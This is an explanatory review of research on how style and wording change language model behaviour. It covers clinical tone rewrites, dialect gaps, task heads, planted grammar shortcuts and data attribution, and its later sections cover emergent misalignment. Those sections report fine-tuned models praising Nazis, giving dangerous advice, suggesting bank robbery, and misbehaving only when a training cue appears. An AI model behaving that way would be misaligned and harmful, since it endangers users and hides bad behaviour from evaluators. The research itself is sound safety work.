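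On the original versions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). That figure covers all four sources. On the two that received tone rewrites, the colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 percentage points, from about 90% to about 80%. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.91 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, never lost more than 3.62 points, but its accuracy on the original versions was only 74.2%.

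High accuracy is easy to reach here because, for each question, one of the two answers is correct in about 85% of cases. A program that always gave that answer would score about 85%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases, so guessing scores 0.5. On whether the patient should come in, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 0.953 on all the original versions to 0.736 on the colourful ones.

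Individual physicians also agreed with the correct answers less often on colourful messages, by about 5 points on the same two sources. Some of this drop may come from how the correct answers were defined. Each physician's own answer counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer for an original message, but not for a rewrite, so agreement would tend to fall even if the rewrite didn't affect anyone's answers. Subtracting the physicians' 5 points from GPT-4o's 10 would therefore not isolate the effect of tone on the model.

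Hedging did not always change the answers in the same direction. In the stomach-pain case, it led all five models to recommend tests. In another case, a cancer patient who had had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. In the hedged version, the patient mentioned "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending the visit and the tests that the physicians wanted for both versions. A developer who read only the first case might conclude that hedging makes the models too cautious, and correcting for that would make the answers in the second case worse.

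### Whether the rewrites changed the content

As with the stomach-pain message, the rewrites may have changed the medical facts. To address this, Gourabathina and colleagues run a second analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. They apply this rule to each question separately, which excludes 9% to 27% of the comparisons, and recalculate the accuracy on the originals for the same cases.

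The table shows the change in accuracy on these stable cases, in percentage points, averaged over the three questions.

| | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
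| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

After filtering, GPT-4o's loss under the colourful tone shrinks from 10.1 points to 5.4, while Qwen's barely changes, from 15.9 to 14.8. Rewrites that altered a case enough to change the physicians' verdict therefore can't explain all of either model's loss, though they could explain up to about half of GPT-4o's. They may explain less, because the filter also removes borderline cases. With only three physicians per version, the majority on a close case can flip by chance, and a model's answers are also likely to be unstable on such cases.

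The researchers selected the cases because the physicians' answers held steady, so the steadiness in the table is not independent evidence that the content survived. A yes-or-no answer is also a coarse measure. A rewrite could make an illness sound somewhat more serious without changing any physician's answer, and a model near its own threshold might reasonably change its answer in response. Gourabathina and colleagues call the remaining loss a conservative lower bound on the models' sensitivity to surface wording. That seems too strong, since they concede that an unchanged verdict does not make two versions clinically equivalent. The analysis does show that the models often changed their recommendations when most physicians would not have, which is useful to know for deployment.

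It is less clear that the tone caused the drop. DeepSeek lost between 13 and 16 points under every kind of rewrite, even though a gender swap changes only a few words. When such different edits have nearly the same effect, the likely cause is something they share. For instance, the model may be unstable under almost any edit, or the researchers may have processed the original and rewritten texts differently. A neutral rewrite, which changes the wording but not the tone or gender, would help separate these possibilities, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The double rewriting in *RATE* serves a similar purpose.

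In the table, tone seems to affect GPT-4o more than gender does, in large part because the columns cover different kinds of message. The gender rewrites include exam questions and other formal descriptions, on which GPT-4o was steadier. On the forum posts and cancer messages alone, and without the filter for stable cases, its accuracy fell by about 5 points when the gender was swapped, 8.5 when it was removed, 10 under the colourful tone and 8.5 under the uncertain one.

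The gender swaps did help to interpret one result. MedGemma was less accurate about visits when the patient was female than when the patient was male. After the researchers swapped the genders, it was still less accurate on the cases that had originally involved women. This suggests that those cases were harder for it for some reason other than the patient's stated gender, which a comparison of male and female patients without the swaps would not have shown.

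All five models predate the study by at least a year, and newer ones may be less sensitive to changes in style. The losses also varied so much among the five that one model's loss is a poor guide to another's.

### Tracing a dialect gap through a language model

The clinical benchmark measures how much the answers change but not why. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) studies a different change of style, dialect, and looks for the cause at each stage of building and running a model. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved reasoning problems less accurately in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than in Standard American English. Across nine smaller open models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.09 points. Misspelling the standard version, scrambling its capitals or translating it into another language lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 points.

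**Meaning.** The two versions might not mean the same thing. Yang checked this with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Sentences that a program had converted into five dialects had a similarity above 0.98 out of 1 to the standard versions. For AAVE tweets that people had rewritten in standard English, the similarity between the two versions was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts.

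This makes large differences in meaning unlikely, but it is a weak test for small ones. The score evidently depends on form as well as meaning: translations of the tweets, which should preserve meaning, scored between 0.534 and 0.872, while copies with some letters swapped scored 0.956. The accuracy gap also comes from a third dataset, ReDial, which this check did not cover.

**Tokenization.** Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer that has "building" as a single token may need three for "buildin'". Yang found that AAVE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. If this extra splitting caused the gap, splitting every text into single characters should reduce it.

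Yang tried this on nine models without retraining them. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, with no significant overall change. With either tokenizer, the models' average uncertainty about the next token over the input was higher for AAVE in 93% of pairs. Yang says in the introduction that the change narrowed the gap in how models process the input, but the detailed results show no consistent narrowing.

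This is the study's most direct test of a cause, because Yang changed one part of the system and kept the rest. The result counts against the idea that splitting words differently at inference produces the gap. The tokenizer could still contribute through training, because the models learned their weights from text that the ordinary tokenizer had split, and any disadvantage this caused would remain after a change of tokenizer. Ruling this out would require training a model on single characters from the start.

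**Internal activity.** Yang next trained a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some fact can be read from a model's internal activity. Using the activity just before the model answered, the probe identified the problem's dialect with at least 99% accuracy. With single characters, its accuracy was between 86% and 99.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probe shows that some trace of the dialect remains in the model when it answers, but not that the model uses it. The two inputs contain different words, so they should be expected to leave different traces, and a model could carry information about dialect that never affects its answers. Work on safety shows a similar gap between style and outcome. Refusal training carries over poorly to unusual literary styles, and in the one open model studied in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026),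 internal activity reflected the style clearly but the safety of the outcome only weakly.

Yang also found that, in the last layer of the models, AAVE versions resembled the standard ones more closely than almost any other altered version did. On ReDial, they had both the highest similarity and the largest loss of accuracy among the changes that kept the meaning. This makes it harder to explain the accuracy gap by internal differences, because the overall distance between two internal states is a poor guide to whether the answers will differ.

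**Training signals.** Yang also asked what the models would learn from the two versions. A language model trains by adjusting its weights to make each next token more probable. For a text x and weights θ, the loss and its gradient are:

ℓ(x; θ) = average over the tokens of −log p(next token | tokens so far)

g(x; θ) = ∇ℓ(x; θ)

The gradient contains one number for each weight, measuring how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Training on two texts with similar gradients would change the model's weights in similar ways. Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

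The gradients for the standard English and AAVE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. The loss was also about 0.56 higher on the AAVE versions, which means the models typically gave each actual next token about 1.75 times as much probability in the standard version as in the AAVE version (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

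The higher loss shows that models predict AAVE less well, but the gradients don't fully support Yang's conclusion that models find dialect content harder to learn from than unrelated standard text. The loss covers every token, so a gradient reflects how to predict spelling and grammar as well as how to solve the problem. Unrelated problems from the same benchmark share a dialect and probably much of their phrasing, which would make their gradients similar without any shared content. Deleting 15% of the letters from the standard version gave a gradient similarity of 0.36, almost the same as for AAVE, yet none of the spelling errors lowered the models' accuracy by more than 1.23 points, so a large difference in gradients is evidently not enough to produce the accuracy gap.

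These gradients also come from finished models, so they show what a model would learn if someone trained it on these texts now, but not when or how it acquired the gap.

**Reward models.** Reward models score a language model's answers in later training, so they could create or widen the gap if they gave standard English higher scores. Yang gave ten reward models the same problem in both dialects, followed by the same correct answer. Eight scored the two dialects significantly differently, but not in a consistent direction. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAVE on logic and planning, and the differences were small. When tokens were scored alone, those that occur only in the dialect texts scored higher than those that occur only in the standard texts.

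These results are evidence against a uniform penalty for AAVE in the reward models. They are weaker evidence about the tested language models, because Yang used public reward models from other providers, which may not have been used to train those language models.

Yang concludes that the disadvantage accumulates at every step. The study finds differences between the dialects at every step, but it doesn't establish that any of them lowers accuracy. Yang altered only one stage, the tokenizer, and the gap remained. Yang describes the work as primarily observational and says that finding where the gap arises would require controlled training.

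### Strengthening a weak signal inside the model

Yang, Li and colleagues (April 2026) go further in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* by changing the internal activity that they propose as a cause. They compared two common ways to give a model the same task, either with an instruction that describes it, as in "The capital city of Japan is", or with a list of examples, as in "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When Llama-3.1-8B had to name antonyms of the same set of words, its accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts.

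The researchers looked at attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words closest to it. For some heads, these words described the task. One head gave "cities" for prompts about capitals, and others gave "opposite" or "reverse" for antonyms. For other heads, which the researchers call retrieval heads, the words were the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

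On average, 73% of the heads that described a task were the same for instructions and examples, so the two don't use entirely separate machinery, which alone might have explained why accuracy differs. The definition is fairly loose, since a head qualifies if at least one of its ten closest words matches a list of task terms in at least 10% of the prompts. The overlap also doesn't show that the shared heads do the same job for both kinds of prompt.

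Yang and colleagues therefore recorded the heads' average output on prompts that gave the task, and inserted it while the model processed only "Japan:", which gives no task. The model then often named the capital, and output recorded from instructions worked about as well as output recorded from examples. Output from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Across the 17 simple tasks in the study, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

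The task heads were less active on prompts that failed than on successful ones, and fewer of them responded. Adding more examples to a prompt usually increased both their activity and the model's accuracy. These are correlations, so the researchers again intervened. On prompts that had produced wrong answers, they replaced the task heads' output with a strengthened version of their average output on successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. As the signal grew stronger, more of the retrieval heads also produced the right answer, which suggests that the effect reaches the output through them.

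This is better evidence of a cause than a probe can give, because changing the activity changed the answer. But it leaves part of the failure unexplained, since some prompts stayed wrong however strong the signal was, and these heads accounted for little of the performance on some tasks. Correcting an answer by strengthening the activity also doesn't prove that weak activity caused the error, just as turning up the volume can make a recording audible when the real problem was background noise.

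The researchers found such interference in some prompts. In one, the examples were "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the model had to complete "Bluesmobile". The intended task was to name each product's maker, so the correct answer was Dodge, but the model answered "America". The Hwasong-6 example also fits the task of naming the product's country, because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. With ambiguous examples like this, the heads for naming the maker were less active and those for naming the country were more active.

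That failure has more to do with content than with style, because the prompt left the task unclear. A developer could fix it by choosing a better example. The harder cases are instructions that are equally clear to a person but activate the task heads to different degrees. Yang and colleagues show where the difference appears inside the model and that strengthening the signal can help. They don't explain why one clear wording produces a weaker signal than another. The cause is presumably in the model's training texts, which these experiments did not change.

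## Experiments that change the training data

The dialect and task-signal experiments both suggested that the training texts were the likely cause, but neither changed those texts. The direct test is to change them, train again and give the new model the same questions. In the earlier notation, f = train(D, r), the researcher changes D and keeps the training procedure and the inputs the same.

Planting a pattern in the training data gives stronger evidence about what causes a behavior than finding a suspicious pattern in existing data, because patterns in ordinary text occur together. If informal messages are also shorter and concentrated on a few topics, any of these features could have led a model to handle them badly. A researcher who plants one pattern knows what changed, as long as the comparison data are otherwise the same.

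Adding a pattern to the training data can show that the pattern is able to produce a fault, but to show that it produced the fault in an existing model, researchers would have to remove the responsible examples from that model's training data and train it again. This is usually too expensive for a large language model. OLMo-2, an open family of models used in the first experiment below, was trained on 3 trillion tokens before the study's fine-tuning. Researchers therefore usually fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples, which tests only the effect of a small amount of data added at the end of training.

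Even fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to repeat each run to allow for the random choices in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for each set of dropped examples, using four random initialisations and three data orders. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Under one test prompt, some copies never gave their name as Hitler, while others did in up to 90% of their answers.

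### A planted link between grammar and subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Chantal Shaib and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to associate a sentence's grammar with a subject area and then rely on the grammar when it answers. They describe grammar with templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A template τ can become a shortcut for a subject area d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

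p(τ | d) ≫ p(τ)

To plant such a link, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own template. A training sentence about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording is vague on purpose, so that no single word gives away the subject area. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples and then tested five variants of each prompt, illustrated here with the simpler question about Paris:

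- **Exact:** the wording from training, "Where is Paris located?"
- **Synonym:** the same template and meaning in other words, "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- **Antonym:** the same template with a changed meaning, "Where is Paris undefined?"
- **Disfluent:** the same template filled with random words, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different template, "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

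The in-domain test presents a fact about a country in the template used for countries in training, while the cross-domain test presents it in another subject's template, such as the one for genres. The correct answer is France in both tests. The table shows in-domain accuracy, then cross-domain accuracy, for the versions of OLMo-2 that were already instruction-tuned.

| Model size | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
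|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7B | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13B | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

On exact templates, the 7B model fell from 0.92 to 0.51 when only the template changed. The correct answer doesn't depend on the template, so the template is style in the sense used here. The researchers had put a regularity into the training data, and it made the model sensitive to style. A developer who saw only the finished model would notice that some phrasings work badly and might try to fix the prompts, even though the fault came from the data.

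Larger models also had the problem. The 13B model handled in-domain paraphrases much better than the 1B model but lost slightly more accuracy on exact templates.

When antonyms changed a sentence's meaning, all three models still gave the original answer, which suggests that grammar can override meaning. Shaib and colleagues open with a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in the planted experiment, disfluent prompts, which put random words in the right template, reduced in-domain accuracy to between 0.13 and 0.24. Accuracy would have stayed high if the template alone triggered the answer, so the models apparently needed some familiar vocabulary as well.

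Memorising which entities go together can't by itself explain these results. A model that always answers "France" after "Paris" would ignore antonyms, as these models did, but it would also give that answer in any template. Accuracy on the exact, synonym and antonym prompts fell by 37 to 54 points when the template changed. The models might still have stored each pair together with the kind of sentence it came in, without learning anything about subject areas. Researchers could check this by training another model on the same facts with the templates shuffled across subjects. If its accuracy fell just as much in an unfamiliar template, the link between templates and subject areas would not be the cause.

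The researchers also looked for the habit in models they had not trained on the planted data. They used prompts from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data built from fixed templates. Here they counted a template as in-domain for a given input if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. On a tweet sentiment task, accuracy on the synonym version was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick showed almost no gap on a sentence-pair task (0.84 and 0.81), which the researchers interpret as memorisation.

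This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the planted experiment. Sorting templates by whether the model succeeds on them almost guarantees a gap, because a model that fails on a template will often fail again when one word is replaced with a synonym. The gap shows that accuracy depends on wording, but a template can be difficult for reasons unrelated to how often it appears in a subject area. The researchers could also confirm training on these datasets only for OLMo-2, and they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative.

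### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that a narrow change to the training data can make a model behave much worse in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention it. The fine-tuned models sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Such broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

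One control dataset kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code. Training on it did not make the models broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. Another kept the insecure answers but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This didn't produce the effect on ordinary questions either, so the insecure code alone can't explain it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns something from an answer that makes sense only if the assistant means harm.

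The models in the second control probably learned from their data, which matters because the control would prove little otherwise. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained with the educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. Dubiński and colleagues, who include Betley, later repeated both controls with seven training runs of GPT-4.1 each, and both groups of models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

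Training data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any area made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, so a quick look through a dataset may miss the examples that cause misalignment.

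A language model instructed to be wrong wrote these answers, and they might have carried over more of its behaviour than the errors alone. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, so hidden cues in another model's wording are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

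In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller open models on good or bad advice about medicine, law or security. Models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers in 16.7% to 35% of cases, compared with at most 0.42% (one answer out of 240) for those trained on good advice. They used only one random seed for each combination, but bad advice led to more misaligned answers in all 12 comparisons.

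Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Vetter and colleagues used eight questions, while Wang and colleagues used 44 and a stricter definition of misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that some models with similar overall rates misbehaved in quite different ways.

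The good-advice controls are also limited because a language model wrote the advice. Its answers probably resembled what the tested models would have said anyway, so training on them changed little. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers people wrote to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The controls therefore show that bad answers matter, but not that fine-tuning on good ones is always harmless.

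Training on human-written text doesn't reliably produce the effect either. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents about villains and domination and found no reliable misalignment. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material had a clear effect. The form of the training data evidently matters as well as its subject, but this experiment changed both the format and the phrasing, so their effects can't be separated.

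### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning amplifies a persona, meaning a character that the model learned to imitate during pre-training, its first and largest stage of training. Pre-training texts include villains and sarcastic advisers as well as helpful experts. A model that imitates a villain or sarcastic adviser more strongly assigns more probability to bad car advice, which reduces its loss on the fine-tuning data. The same character also gives bad advice about money and medicine, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

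To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. One, which they call the toxic persona, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. Adding one of them made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their fine-tuning runs produced. Features they picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never caused misalignment.

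Adding a villainous feature shows only that the feature can produce misaligned answers, which is not very surprising. Subtracting it from a model that is already misaligned is better evidence, because this tests whether the misalignment depends on the feature. But no single character explains all of the misbehaviour. Several of the features Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm, and none produced the same mix of misbehaviour as a fine-tuned model.

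A second explanation is that some rules are easier to learn than others. Bad medical advice fits at least two rules, a narrow one ("give harmful medical advice") and a broad one ("be harmful"), so the training data leave the task underspecified, like the pictures of stars and moons. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than the narrow one. Training would then tend to find the broad solution first.

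If so, the narrow solution should exist but require extra pressure to reach. Paulo and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues obtained narrow misalignment by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, but a later comparison of several such methods found none that perfectly kept the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. No run that fit the data at least as well as another was also much better aligned. This is consistent with the second explanation, but they tried only one model and one dataset, and a different kind of change might have worked.

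The persona explanation is compatible with the efficiency explanation, since it describes what the broad solution might be and the efficiency explanation covers why training would favor that solution. Each needs its own evidence, because steering a feature can't show that the solution was easier to learn, nor can comparing losses show that it involves a character.

The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a third possibility, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning does seem to weaken some useful behaviour, though. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the researchers strengthened features that had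 become less active after fine-tuning, and strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave better.

### What the newer experiments add

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model turns into a different character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

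The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts an individual answer, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and showed the internal layer with the best result. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so open-endedness may explain part of the pattern. The result is still evidence against a complete change of character that affects every prompt equally, but it could fit a persona that some prompts evoke more strongly than others.

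Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while trying to keep its content. For example, they rewrote an assistant's stated taste in music as a Python function that returned the same opinion. Training on the code versions instead of the conversational ones reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across their datasets. Most of the test questions resemble ordinary conversation, so the code versions were less like them in form. But the rewriting may also have changed the content. Bad medical advice inside a function is less clearly advice to a patient, and a model could reasonably treat it as less harmful.

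Format also affected the internal changes. For each dataset used to train Olmo, Li and colleagues identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with misalignment. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity of 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. These results are evidence against a single mechanism shared by every dataset, and they weaken any version of the efficiency explanation that requires one. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active in both the insecure-code model and the advice models. The two groups used different models and methods, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

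Style in the training data can also mislead experimenters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but that much of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the lengths were equalised while preserving the meaning, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. The newer result doesn't show that length explains theirs, but it is a reason to match the length of good and bad examples before drawing conclusions about a repair.

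### When a cue brings the behaviour back

A model trained on a mix of good and bad examples can look safe on ordinary questions but still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by asking the same kinds of question with and without a cue from training. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

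| Training data | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes for other dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
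| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the result for one of the original controls, the educational framing. That framing prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but a prompt about preparing class materials brought some of it back in GPT-4.1. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate with that prompt was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt, so the prompt alone was not the cause.

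Training on harmless chat afterwards worked much better than mixing it in, though not perfectly. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the cue was present. This may help explain why the toxic persona feature became more active in Wang and colleagues' mixtures when only 5% of the data were bad, even though their standard test still found no misalignment. The feature may have detected behaviour that the test questions did not bring out.

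A likely reason is that, in the mixed data, the form of a request predicts which kind of answer follows. Coding templates come with insecure code, and ordinary chat comes with helpful answers. A model can fit both by using the form to determine which kind of answer to give, much as the models in Shaib and colleagues' experiment used grammar as a clue to the subject. Training in one condition then affects behaviour in others, to an extent that depends partly on style. Ordinary test questions don't contain the cue for bad behaviour, so a developer who adds good examples until the model passes may have taught it to misbehave when the cue is present.

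## Tracing a changed behaviour to training examples

When a fine-tuned model's behaviour changes, the developer usually has thousands of training examples and, unlike a researcher who planted bad ones, doesn't know which to suspect. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a given behaviour, so the developer knows which to inspect first.

The most direct method is to retrain the model with one example left out at a time. For a dataset of 5,900 examples, with 12 runs per example to average out randomness in training, this would take 70,800 runs, and the effect of a single example would probably be too small to detect. Attribution methods instead use one trained model to estimate the results of those runs.

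### The influence formula

The calculation starts with a measure of the behaviour, φ, which gives one number for any setting θ of the model's weights. φ could be the loss on one harmful answer, or an average over many answers. It has to change smoothly with the weights, so a count of harmful answers won't work.

Now suppose that training gave one example, z, slightly more weight than the others. With n examples and an extra weight of ε, training would minimise:

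average of ℓ(zᵢ; θ) over all n examples + ε ℓ(z; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the standard derivation. At the minimum, the gradient of this whole expression is zero. As ε increases from zero, the weights have to move so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives:

H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

This is the movement of the weights. Multiplying it by the gradient of the behaviour gives the effect on φ:

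influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

- **∇ℓ(z)** is the gradient of the example's loss, with one number per weight. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- **H** is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for each weight. It measures the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
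- **∇φ** is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights. The ᵀ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication produces a single number.

A positive influence means more weight on z would increase φ. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in φ is the influence divided by n, with the sign reversed.

For example, suppose a model has only one weight, θ, and always predicts that number. Its loss on a training number z is (θ − z)²/2. For the training numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is their mean, 4. If φ is θ, then ∇φ and H are both 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is 6, and the formula predicts that removing it would lower θ by 6/4 = 1.5. The actual fall is 2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 2. The formula is exact only for tiny changes in an example's weight, and removing one of four examples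 is a large change. With thousands of examples, this error becomes small.

When a model has several weights, curvature can change which training example has the most influence. Suppose φ rises equally with each of two weights, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Example A has the gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Based on the gradients alone, A has an influence of 2 and B has an influence of 1. Dividing by the curvature reduces A's influence to 0.2 and leaves B's at 1. A has less influence despite its larger gradient because changing the first weight raises the loss on the rest of the training data more steeply, so A moves that weight very little.

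### Gradient similarity

A model with 7 billion weights would have a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. Paulo and colleagues fine-tune only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and approximate the Hessian using EK-FAC, but the calculation is still slow.

A cheaper method drops H and compares the directions of the two gradients by cosine similarity:

similarity = ∇φᵀ∇ℓ(z) / (|∇φ| |∇ℓ(z)|)

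If φ is the loss on harmful answers, a high similarity means that a training step on z would also make those answers more probable. The similarity leaves out the correction that reversed the order of A and B. It also ignores how much an example would change the weights, because it divides by the lengths of the gradients.

The derivation of both methods assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. But a language model's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training well before reaching one. Paulo and colleagues' models, for example, went through their data only once. An influence score is therefore a prediction of what retraining would do, and it needs to be checked.

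### Testing the scores by retraining

In the retraining test, researchers remove the examples that an attribution method identifies, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Training on less data can itself change a model, so the result should be compared with models retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. As a further check, researchers can remove the lowest-scoring examples instead, which should have the opposite effect.

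Paulo and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, and 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Fine-tuning on the full set produced emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned.

The researchers used the same questions to calculate φ. They subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, so that better and worse answers contributed to the gradient with opposite signs. Anything common to all the answers, such as being in English, then mostly cancelled out. Using the same questions to calculate the scores and to test them could have made the method look better than it was, but scores based on only 22 of the 44 questions predicted the results on the full set about as well.

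For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. The table shows the approximate share of misaligned answers after removing a fifth of the data, averaged over 12 training runs.

| Examples removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Highest-scoring fifth | 40% | no significant change |
| Lowest-scoring fifth | almost 55% | 47% |

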